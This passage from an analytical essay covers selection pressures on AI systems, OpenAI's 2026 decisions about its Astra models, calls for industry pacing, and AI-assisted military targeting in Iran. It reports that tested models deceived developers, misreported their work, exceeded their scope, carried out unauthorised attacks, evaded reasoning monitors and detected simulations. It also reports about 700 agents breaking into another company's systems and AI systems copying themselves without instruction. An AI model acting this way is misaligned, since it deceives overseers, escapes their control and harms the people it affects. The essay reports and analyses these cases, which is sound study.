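After 2,000 generations of this game, 40 per cent of users in groups of four still gave public-spirited instructions, compared with 11 per cent in groups of 64. Welfare, on a scale from the worst possible total to the best, was 65 per cent in the small groups and 4 per cent in the large ones. Large groups also had low welfare in the other two games, at 23 and 15 per cent. Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups do better because some of them happen to consist entirely of public-spirited assistants, and these groups earn so much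 that others copy their members.

The pressure to imitate was mild. A user copied an equally successful peer half the time, and a peer with the largest possible earnings advantage 73 per cent of the time. This slight bias was enough because it operated for thousands of generations. Unlike the agents in the arithmetic market, the simulated users made choices, but each choice depended so heavily on what others earned that replacing one user would have changed very little.

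The simulation has no switching costs or brand loyalty, and the assistants can't talk to one another or build a reputation. Willis and colleagues describe their analysis as "structural rather than predictive", meaning that it identifies where imitation leads but not how long that takes.

### When selection is slow

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, proved a lower limit on how long selection takes. Suppose a favoured type of AI starts at a fraction *z*₀ of a rival type's population, and its expected log growth per generation is higher by *d*. The expected number of generations before it catches up is at least ln(1/*z*₀)/*d*, because it starts behind by ln(1/*z*₀) on a logarithmic scale and closes the gap by *d* per generation on average. This is a minimum because the favoured type may overtake its rival in the last generation rather than exactly match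 it. The result extends the market-share calculation for the Production Web to populations that suffer random shocks.

If the favoured type starts with one member for every 19 of its rival, an advantage of 0.01, or roughly 1 per cent a generation, means at least 294 generations on average, since ln 19 is 2.94. An advantage of 0.22, or roughly 25 per cent, lowers the minimum to 13. Lo and Zhao define an AI generation as one cycle of training and deployment, which takes from a few months to a year. At three months per generation, the minimum is more than 70 years in the first case and a little over three in the second.

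Selection was relatively fast in the arithmetic market. When tokens cost money, descendants of the most successful of the 20 founding prompts made up 93 per cent of the final population on average, and in eight of the ten runs every surviving agent descended from one founder. Growing from one-twentieth to 93 per cent in 25 rounds requires an average advantage of about 0.22 a round. Some of that growth was luck, since the leading founder's share reached 32 per cent even in the neutral version. The design also sped up selection by removing about two agents in 20 each round and copying only from the top five. A real company can replace a prompt in an afternoon, but selection would be that fast only if the company could find out as quickly which prompts are profitable.

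Lo and Zhao's main result also complicates Hendrycks's prediction, because in their model selection can favour AI that helps people. AI systems from one family share code and hardware, so a single failure can hit all of them, and they may need people to restore them. Let *p* be the chance of such a failure in each generation, *f* the share of a family's copies that help people, and *c* the fraction of resources that helping costs. If people restore only the helpful copies, and AI cannot restore itself, the family's long-run growth depends on

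*p* ln *f* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *cf*).

This is highest at *f* = *p*/*c*, or at *f* = 1 if *p*/*c* is greater than 1. With a 5 per cent chance of failure and a 10 per cent cost, selection favours a family in which half the copies help people. A family that never helps dies out at the first failure, while one that always helps grows too slowly in normal times. The advantage of helping disappears if people restore all AI alike, or if AI becomes good enough at restoring itself.

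Slow selection can also mislead observers, because behaviour can stay mostly good for decades before it gets much worse. Lo and Zhao simulated what happens after people stop penalising unhelpful AI. During the first human generation, or 50 AI generations, the average share of helpful behaviour stayed at 87 per cent or more in all three cases. The eventual shares were 48, 38 and 20 per cent, and the last was too low for people to survive in the model. Getting close to those levels took 12 to 45 human generations. Lo and Zhao caution that their thresholds are theoretical, because nobody has good estimates of the quantities involved.

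### Breeding or running wild

People chose the payment rules, the penalties and the models in all this work, and some critics think this human design makes the comparison with wild nature misleading. In *The Selfish Machine* (2025), the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accepted that AI can meet Lewontin's three conditions but pointed out that dog breeding meets them too. Breeders who wanted obedient dogs kept aggressive ones from reproducing, and got dogs that are the opposite of selfish. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks defines natural selection broadly enough to include breeding, then draws conclusions that follow only if selection is blind.

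AI development also differs from wild evolution in that engineers can borrow improvements from competing products and replace a whole design at once, whereas most genetic changes are small and pass only from parent to offspring. GPT-5, for example, did not emerge from competition among slightly different copies of GPT-4. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), a companion to their other paper, Lo and Zhao likewise distinguish selection among existing agents from two faster routes, in which later agents inherit learned improvements or agents themselves direct the search for better versions.

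Boudry and Friederich accept that breeding can produce dangerous AI, since an army could breed AI systems to kill. They also accept that AI systems could become as dangerous as Hendrycks fears if they began copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing power. Such systems would have "gone feral", like a domestic animal that escapes and chooses its own mates. They disagree with Hendrycks about whether ordinary market competition is enough to produce this.

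The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels addressed the question in April 2026. Their paper, as summarised in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes *breeder* scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from *ecosystem* scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. Boudry replied that they had overstated how close ecosystem scenarios are. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argued that breeding can go wrong too. Breeders of complex AI can judge only how it behaves, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. An AI that deceives people could also gain leverage over them and use it to start reproducing on its own. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions to do so, and call for immediate regulation even though experts disagree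 about the danger.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry is not persuaded. He notes that breeders judged dogs by looks and behaviour for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. A moth with deceptive wing markings leaves more offspring if they work, but Boudry argues that a deployed language model's future copies don't depend on whether it fools anyone. He also objects to demanding precaution whenever someone can imagine a catastrophe, because giving up a technology also does harm. Opposition to nuclear power, for instance, led to more deaths from burning fossil fuels.

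The simulated market partly supports both sides. It was breeding, because the researchers controlled every copy. But a prompt's future copies depended on how much money it made, which is the link Boudry finds missing. Any company that drops its unprofitable prompts and adapts the profitable ones creates the same link without letting AI reproduce by itself. Human control over copying therefore protects people only as far as they select for the things they care about. Managers who look only at costs, for example, may breed silent calculators.

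People who select for the right trait may still get an imitation of it. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, people penalise AI they judge unhelpful by cutting its reproduction, and they misjudge one system in ten. Being helpful reduces an AI's growth by 10 per cent, and faking helpfulness reduces it by 15 per cent. Selection favours real helpfulness if the penalty is between about 12 and 56 per cent. Below that range, openly selfish systems do better. Above it, fakers do better, because genuinely helpful systems still suffer the harsh penalty whenever people misjudge them.

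AI systems have also acted outside their developers' control. Lo and Zhao describe a 2026 test at OpenAI in which about 700 agents took part in breaking into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. A reader of Boudry's essay cited the incident to him as proof that AI had gone feral. The incident does suggest that AI software can do more than wait for instructions, but it was not evolution, which would have required the agents to leave lasting copies that differed in how well they spread. Müller and colleagues likewise say that the self-copying seen so far did not result from evolution, though it could allow evolution to begin.

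The two sides are closer on policy. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller and his co-authors want people to keep "absolute and complete" central control over AI reproduction, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, add that regulators would need a measurable way to tell when a system becomes able to evolve. A ban on self-replication would not have affected the arithmetic market, because no agent there copied itself.

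## Decisions inside AI companies, 2023 to 2026: a dismissal, a shelved model and calls to slow down

Unlike the agents in the arithmetic market, the people who run AI companies can turn down a profitable option because they dislike where the market is heading. Between 2023 and 2026 they dismissed a chief executive, cancelled a flagship model weeks before its release, and asked governments to slow the whole industry down. The replacement test applies to each case, but it also matters whether the choice had a lasting effect.

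### Five days in November 2023

On Friday, November 17, 2023, the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. The board belonged to a non-profit that controlled the company, and its duty was to the non-profit's mission rather than to investors. Four of its six members voted for the dismissal: Ilya Sutskever, who was OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. The other two members were Altman and the chair, Greg Brockman. The board said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave no examples.

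The vote depended heavily on who was on the board. Three other directors had left earlier that year, and nobody had replaced them. Had they stayed, the board would have had nine members, and the same four people would have been one vote short of a majority. Sutskever later testified in a lawsuit that he had considered the removal for at least a year and had been waiting for a board whose majority was not obviously friendly with Altman. Taken by itself, the dismissal passes the replacement test about as clearly as the 6–4 vote in *AI 2027*.

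The dismissal lasted five days. Investors had no power to vote the directors out, but OpenAI needed their money. Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued the company at $86 billion. The dismissal put that sale in doubt, so the staff stood to lose a large payout as well as a leader most of them liked. Microsoft had committed a reported $13 billion, supplied the computers and held a licence to much of OpenAI's technology. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered Altman and Brockman a new research group at Microsoft, which soon made clear that it would hire the rest of the staff too. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Sutskever also signed, and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Late on Tuesday the board agreed to take Altman back. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their seats,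 and only D'Angelo stayed.

On a selection account, three different outside directors would also have had to give in. An AI company needs researchers, capital and computers, and in 2023 a rival could offer all three to anyone who wanted to leave. The directors had the legal right to hold out, but if they had, Altman would probably have continued at Microsoft with most of the same people and much of the same technology. After some months of disruption, the main difference would have been which company employed them and who made the profits.

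The best case for the opposite view is that the board could have used its five days better. It gave Microsoft almost no warning and the staff no evidence. Its first interim chief executive, Mira Murati, wanted Altman back, so it replaced her within two days. It also asked Dario Amodei, who had left OpenAI and co-founded its rival Anthropic, about taking the job and merging the two companies, but he declined. If the directors had published their reasons on the Friday and had a willing successor ready, they might have kept enough of the staff to survive. Nadella also chose to make his offer, and the employees' threat would have been much weaker without it, although almost any chief executive with billions at stake would have tried something similar.

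Which reading is right depends on how many of the 700 would have left, and how many signed because of the share sale or because their colleagues were signing. This is unknown because the threat was never tested. The directors' motives matter too. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the affair for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal came from a breakdown in trust and not from concern about safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary of the review. If the firm was right, even a lasting dismissal might not have made the company more cautious, and the episode is a weak example of a decision moment for the AI transition.

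### The model that OpenAI did not release

Altman was still in charge in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI slowed down more than once. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, the company paused new model training for two weeks, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI had taken a week to notice the break-in. On August 7 the company said it could not rule out that its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, had "critical" hacking abilities. It then stopped any internal work that fell short of stricter security rules, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. This may have been the first time a leading lab publicly slowed a model because of its possible hacking abilities.

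Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a further pause only days after Anthropic had insisted that its own precautions were good enough for it to carry on. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public and competing for the same customers. Their different choices therefore look like good evidence that the people in charge make a difference, although the pressures on them were not equal. OpenAI had just suffered an embarrassing accident, and TechSpot noted that a little over a week before OpenAI said it was slowing down, Senator Bernie Sanders had threatened Senate action against companies that did not.

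OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages from September 3, starting with businesses so that they could fix their own security holes first. On September 28 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had cancelled the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was less lazy but fell short at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what work it had done (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, Milwaukee Sun). The *Journal* added that tests had found more deception than in GPT-6 Astra, including cases where the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that the model also tended to go beyond its task without checking back for directions.

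No law required OpenAI to do this. Under OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees them. The company overhauled its safety controls in August 2026, so the procedure may have changed, but a few executives evidently still made the final decision. They also had reasons to go ahead. OpenAI's annual developer conference was the next day, and Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, pointed out that some users were already promising to switch to Anthropic.

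The strongest sign that somebody made a real choice in cancelling GPT-6.1 is that OpenAI did release GPT-6 Astra. On the day of the cancellation, the UK's AI Security Institute published tests of Astra, which had been out for less than a month. In simulations, it carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. For example, it invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. The model often showed signs of detecting that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets that it had described as real. Neither the market nor the law had prevented Astra's release, so whoever stopped GPT-6.1 made a judgement that other people could have made differently.

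The selection reading starts from what customers want. OpenAI had designed GPT-6.1 Astra to do more complex work without help. A company that leaves an agent alone with its files for a day needs to know that the agent will stick to the job and report honestly on it afterwards. An agent that does neither is both a worse product and a more dangerous one, and where errors are penalised, competition favours accuracy. Investors had also begun to react badly to news about unsafe models, as Jackson noted. AI companies also drop models that disappoint in other ways. Fortune (2023) relayed a report that OpenAI had abandoned a model called Arrakis because it was not efficient enough. On this view, more reckless executives would also have shelved GPT-6.1 after seeing the same test results.

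### Fifty days later

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, fifty days after it confirmed the cancellation. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, so customers waited between 17 and 47 days longer than planned for a new flagship. Keverenge (2026) recounts in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* that the company released two cheaper models in the meantime, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra. OpenAI had also said that it would keep using GPT-6.1 Astra's base model, the underlying network that further training turns into a product, which was the most expensive part of the cancelled version.

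It is less clear whether the wait produced a safer model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Poor reporting was one of the two faults Jain had named in September. OpenAI may therefore have held GPT-6.2 to a standard close to "not much worse than the model already on sale", which is easier to meet than "safe". In his discussion of the system card, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks models are getting better at recognising tests, so a similar score from a newer model means the company is losing ground.

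Two facts would help most in judging how much the cancellation mattered. The first is how GPT-6.1 Astra scored on the tests used for both its predecessor and its successor. If it scored far worse than either, most companies would probably have held it back, but if the scores were close, the decision depended more on the people who made it. The second is when OpenAI planned, before September, to release GPT-6.2. If the plan was always mid-November, the company skipped a version without delaying later ones.

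### How much time one company can buy

Rivals released new models in the meantime. The Chinese lab Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, as The Next Web reported that month, and put its weights online for anyone to download on November 4. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November. OpenAI presented GPT-6.2 Astra partly as a cheaper and better alternative to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which was already out. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) lists a lead of 5.5 points on a test of professional work, at a twentieth of the cost, and a 20 per cent cut in OpenAI's own prices.

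When one developer holds back an ability, it delays the world's access only by its lead over the next developer that doesn't hold back. If OpenAI pauses alone, that next developer is Anthropic. The research group Epoch AI found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that the two companies' best models roughly tie on its index of benchmarks. By pausing, OpenAI can therefore keep its own model from doing damage for a few weeks, but it hardly changes when the world has a model that good.

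Suppose instead that every company with a closed model, one whose weights it keeps private, paused on the same day. The next most advanced developers would be those that publish their weights. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. If the closed labs paused together, anyone could therefore download a model as good as today's best in roughly three months, and nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. The 17 to 47 days that OpenAI lost are between a fifth and a half of those three months.

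Three months is a rough figure and could be too low. Developers who are behind learn from those ahead, partly by training on the answers of stronger models, and they would have less to learn from if the leaders stopped. Raschka also compared only publicly available models. A lab that holds back a system well ahead of those models might gain more time than his figure suggests, as long as no rival has a similar one.

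The gap also varies by ability. In October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in hacking, where a delay would help defenders most. A week later, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro for anyone to download. Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. This took away about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model, which had scored 33 per cent.

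### Asking everyone to slow down

If going first achieves so little, it makes sense to ask for a rule that covers everyone. *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 28, 2026, asked the US government to back an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed it by that date. In September, Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him.

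The companies had for some time made their own restraint depend on what their rivals did. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its safety requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it would first confirm that the risk had changed and say publicly what it was doing. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this statement at the time. Anthropic had a similar clause in the October 2024 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. If a rival went ahead without equivalent precautions, Anthropic might lower its own, and would then press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind likewise wrote in its *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 that whether it adopted the framework's measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

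These clauses allow a company to relax its commitments but do not require it to. OpenAI did not wait for other companies when it paused in August or when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Still, a promise that lapses when a rival defects resembles the agreement among ten labs in the hold-back calculation. That calculation and *AI 2040* both assume there are inspectors, whereas real labs mostly have to rely on each other's press releases to know what their rivals are doing.

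In November, Amodei proposed a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the labs and let the government block risky training. A lab with a much stronger model would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. OpenAI has asked for a looser combination of voluntary standards among the leading labs, "with or without government support", and international rules on when development should slow or stop.

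Amodei's waiting period is about as long as the lead Raschka measured. If each wait delayed the American labs by its full length, one wait would use up most or all of their three-month lead, and a second would put Kimi's successors ahead. The actual delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep working with older models during the wait. But an American law would not bind Moonshot, so over several generations of models the plan needs either a Chinese counterpart or a much larger lead than the American labs had with the models on sale in December.

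### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture is when an industry gets regulators to serve its interests, usually by keeping competitors out. The suspicion is reasonable, because inspectors and risk assessments are a small expense for a company with billions in revenue but a large one for a newcomer. Anthropic would also gain from any rule that kept the leading firms in their current order.

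The accusation fits the waiting period less well. The wait would restrict whoever has the strongest model, and Anthropic is usually among the top two or three companies. A lab six months behind would lose nothing and could catch up. Whether the accusation is fair therefore depends largely on where a law sets its threshold. A law that covers only the few leading companies mainly restrains those asking for it, but Sacks has a much better case if it also covers small firms and those that publish their weights.

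Jackson distrusts the companies as much as Sacks does but draws the opposite conclusion. He thought OpenAI was right to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra but was alarmed that the decision was OpenAI's to make. He argues that even if OpenAI keeps behaving sensibly, Anthropic may take advantage of a delay, and Google, Meta and Musk's SpaceXAI have every reason to hurry past safety concerns because they are behind. He wants governments to assess new models and decide whether the public can have them.

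No government has taken on that job as a result of the calls. As of December 4, members of Congress had proposed three major bills on advanced AI, and none was law, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, published that month by the newsletter Transformer. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, comes closest to Amodei's plan. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start, six times as long as the lead over Kimi. Trump told foreign leaders on November 19 that the United States opposes "any form of robust regulation". Some binding rules exist, such as California's transparency law for advanced AI, but OpenAI was already adapting to them in May, before anyone had signed the letter.

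Someone who believes in decision moments could cite September, when Amodei called for a slowdown and three of his main competitors publicly agreed within weeks. If anticipation drives the race, news of that kind should slow it, and if Congress passes a law, historians may well trace it to Amodei's first essay. There is less evidence that the labs changed what they did. Two months after Altman backed the call, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, the first model on sale that it rated "High" for the ability to improve AI, the kind of ability the letter was about. OpenAI added safeguards but did not wait for the other labs or for a law.

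The chief executives also provide a replacement test. Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Musk have different temperaments and a long history of quarrels, yet all four came to argue that everyone should slow down and nobody should have to do it alone. This suggests that the position comes with the job. But the others may have been imitating Amodei, or all four may have been reacting to the same run of accidents. They also spoke within a few weeks of each other, so their statements can't be treated as four independent trials.

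The labs' training schedules from before and after September would show whether any lab slowed down because of the calls, but the labs keep these schedules secret. A bill with a date and a threshold would reveal more than another letter, because each company would have to lobby for or against a delay whose cost it could measure in lost sales.

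## Military targeting and military contracts in 2026

When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, AI helped the US military strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Selection accounts often use armies as an example, because an army that decides too slowly can lose a war. The same week, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms for using its AI while several rivals could replace it, so the dispute is a natural test of whether a company that refuses gets replaced.

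### From data to an approved strike

The US military plans strikes with Maven Smart System, software that the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. CSIS, a Washington think tank, explains how it works in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar and documents on one map. Image-recognition models draw yellow boxes around possible targets. When a user selects one, the software uses time, distance and fuel to rank the aircraft or missiles that could hit it. The user then picks a weapon, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. Language models, at first Anthropic's Claude, help users search documents and find patterns in thousands of detections.

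CSIS says the first day's total in Iran was ten times what was possible before Maven. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven performed as well as an Iraq war targeting team of more than 2,000.

Image recognition is most useful for targets that move or that nobody has identified before. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) uses accounts from former officials to describe the slower process usually followed for a fixed target, such as a naval base. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, keeps a list of such targets that goes back decades, and military lawyers review it. People look at each target again in the last day or two before a strike. If something seems odd, they can ask for a computer comparison of old and new satellite images.

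Formally, a commander decides which targets to strike. Just Security's legal analysis *When Intelligence Fails* describes the official cycle, in which the commander states objectives and staff then propose targets, verify them and match weapons to them. The commander then approves the strikes and assigns forces to plan and carry out the missions. Afterward, analysts assess the results. Targeting officers and military lawyers share responsibility for checking that each target is lawful. The military also says that people make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

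### The school in Minab

One target on the first day was a compound in the southern city of Minab that US records listed as a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The compound included the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school. Three missiles hit the school compound during morning lessons. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported 182 deaths.

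The school building had once belonged to the base. Between 2013 and 2016 it was fenced off from the base, given its own entrances and painted blue and pink. Ten years later, the Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplies target data, still labelled the building as military. According to Just Security, Central Command officers reportedly used this entry without checking it against recent images. A separate surveillance tool had picked up the changes, but its findings never reached the database, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

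Nearly everyone agrees that the data was out of date, but they disagree about how much AI contributed to the mistake. Albergotti's sources blame the people who compiled the list. They think AI might have prevented the strike, since even a simple internet search could have turned up the school. CNN's sources put more blame on senior commanders. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that commanders, rushing to supply targets, bypassed the Pentagon targeting platform's warnings for "expediency", even though the warnings showed that intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date. Other press reports, which O'Connor summarises, cite US officials who also blame over-reliance on AI. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in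 AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

Most of these accounts could be true together. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, reports that Maven supported almost all of the roughly 13,500 US strikes in Iran, so it probably supported this one too. If Maven took the old entry from the database and offered it as a target, Bloomberg's report would be right, Palantir could still say that the software had worked as designed, and the people who left the entry uncorrected and bypassed the warnings would still be responsible for the strike. Just Security considers a similar possibility, in which AI gave an old human error "a false aura of analytical confidence". It is unclear whether reviewers would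 have looked harder at the same entry on paper. They might not have, given that the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, reportedly because it relied on an outdated map.

The commanders who bypassed the warnings made a real choice, and a different one could have saved the children. Their choice was probably not a decision moment for the AI transition, though, because the military kept relying on Maven after the strike.

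The official inquiry could settle much of this. Cohen reports that an investigating general from outside Central Command submitted findings in April, which the command then kept. By early July, nobody had ordered the detailed intelligence review that almost always follows a notable strike. Cohen's sources said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of 2025, when such a review contradicted President Trump's claim that American bombs had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme. The head of the agency that wrote that review later lost his job. A US official gave a more innocent explanation, saying the inquiry was meant to replace the review and needed more time because the failures went back years. The Pentagon had still not released the findings as of November 26, according to O'Connor.

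### Eighty-six seconds

The time available to review each target depends on how many people share the work and how many approvals each target needs. A single approver handling 1,000 targets in 24 hours would have about 86 seconds for each, which could suggest a rubber stamp. Twenty approvers working in parallel would have nearly 29 minutes for each target. If every target also needed separate approval from a targeting officer, a lawyer and a commander, and the same twenty people shared the work, they would have just under ten minutes for each approval.

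The number of strikes per day can't show whether human approval was real, even if we knew the number of approvers, because people can review fixed targets long before a war begins. More time also helps only if reviewers use it to look at the right information. A reviewer who spent 29 minutes on the old database entry for Minab would still have approved the strike, while one with 86 seconds and a search engine might have found the school.

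Records of what approvers did would be better evidence. A log could show how long each person had a target open, the date of the newest image they looked at, which warnings they dismissed and how many targets they rejected. Suppose that 1 per cent of 1,000 proposed targets are mistakes and that approvers catch half of them. Each target then has a 0.5 per cent chance of rejection, and the chance of no rejections is 0.995^1000, or about 0.7 per cent. If the log showed no rejections, either mistakes were much rarer than 1 per cent or the approvers were not really checking.

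The military could find out which by adding fake targets to the queue during exercises, such as an obvious hospital, and counting how many the approvers stop. It could also compare busy days with quiet ones. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. If approvers rejected a much smaller share on February 28, the first day, than on an average day, they probably checked targets less carefully because of the pace, unless that day's targets had gone through more checks beforehand. If approvers almost never changed anything on any day, the military would already have handed off the decisions to Maven.

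Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on preventing civilian deaths, told O'Connor that whether anyone checks a decision afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine makes it. He added that militaries rarely ask for AI tools with features that protect civilians, so they don't get such tools. The Foreign Policy In Focus commentary notes that no rule requires a pause, an independent audit or a public account after a strike like the one on Minab.

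### Speed before victory

Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said in March that AI was helping American leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react". The war has not shown that faster decisions are enough to win. By July, Cooper was reportedly telling the White House that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, and in November Iran was still attacking US forces and oil tankers. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, thinks leaders have confused the pace and scale of strikes with victory.

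On March 9, nine days after the first strikes, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg wrote that Maven would become a "program of record", which gives it a long-term place in the budget. He argued that the investment was necessary to keep a "decision advantage". Maven spread because officials expected faster decisions to win wars. They committed to the system before they could tell from this war whether they were right.

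### One supplier refuses

Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on the military's classified networks, through a partnership with Palantir that began in November 2024. Its contract barred the military from using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans".

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) draws on a court opinion to recount the dispute over these limits. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On February 24, he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to agree. Anthropic refused on February 26, and the next day Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. The war began on February 28, with Claude reportedly still running in Maven.

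On March 3, Hegseth formally declared Claude a "supply chain risk", and three days later a Pentagon official ordered its removal within 180 days, by September 2. Emil Michael, the under secretary who made the case against Anthropic, worried that the company could alter its model or make it stop working. He cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. According to media reports in the court record, the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding and said it had no remote "kill switch".

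OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have since agreed to supply AI for classified networks. CSIS considered it unclear which of their models, if any, would replace Claude in Maven. Hegseth's directive applied to AI contracts in general, so the new suppliers probably had to accept "any lawful use" or something close to it. If they did, Anthropic lost the business by refusing and its two limits no longer apply, but if one of them negotiated similar limits in different words, those limits remain in force under that supplier. The contracts would show which happened.

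The refusal made almost no difference to the first strikes on Iran, because the military kept using Claude. Even if the Pentagon had accepted both limits, they would not have protected the school in Minab, because neither covered a strike on a foreign target that a commander approves.

The refusal did cause the Pentagon some trouble over a longer period. Michael said the department had depended on a single AI vendor, and that connecting another to its classified systems took a lot of work. He promised it would never rely on one model again. Anthropic had some leverage because no substitute was ready. The Pentagon responded by lining up several, so the next supplier that refuses will have less leverage.

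Similarly, Google, an early partner in Project Maven, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir took over and the project grew. By 2026, Google was willing to supply the military's classified networks. In both cases the military replaced the company that refused, as a selection account predicts.

A joint refusal might have worked better, but a single company could undo it because the Pentagon needs only one willing supplier. The ten labs that could each take a dangerous shortcut face the same problem.

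### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the government under two laws, with opposite results. In August, the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) described a ban on all defence contractors doing business with Anthropic, "even if unrelated to the military", and called the government's supporting record "slim". The judge set aside one of the two risk designations as "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley (2026) in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*.

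The other designation relied on a broader 2018 law and went before a federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, because it did not want to manage how the military gets "vital AI technology during an active military conflict" (quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On September 25 it ruled two to one for the Pentagon, so the military can continue removing Claude and barring it from defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

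The majority thought a supplier could create a security risk by changing how its product works, even with good intentions. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the military can't keep using old versions forever. Judge Karen Henderson disagreed. She read the law as a defence against sabotage and deception, but Anthropic had stated its limits openly in a contract. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

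If the ruling survives any appeal, a company that refuses the Pentagon's terms could lose more than its own contract, because other defence contractors would also have to remove its products from their military work. Hegseth is therefore more likely than Amodei to have created a decision moment. A different defence secretary could have let the contract end and bought from another company. The military would have had much the same technology, but other AI companies would have had less to fear from refusing. The effect also depends on the courts, since one more vote against the Pentagon would have changed the outcome of the September ruling.

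### What Trump and Xi agreed

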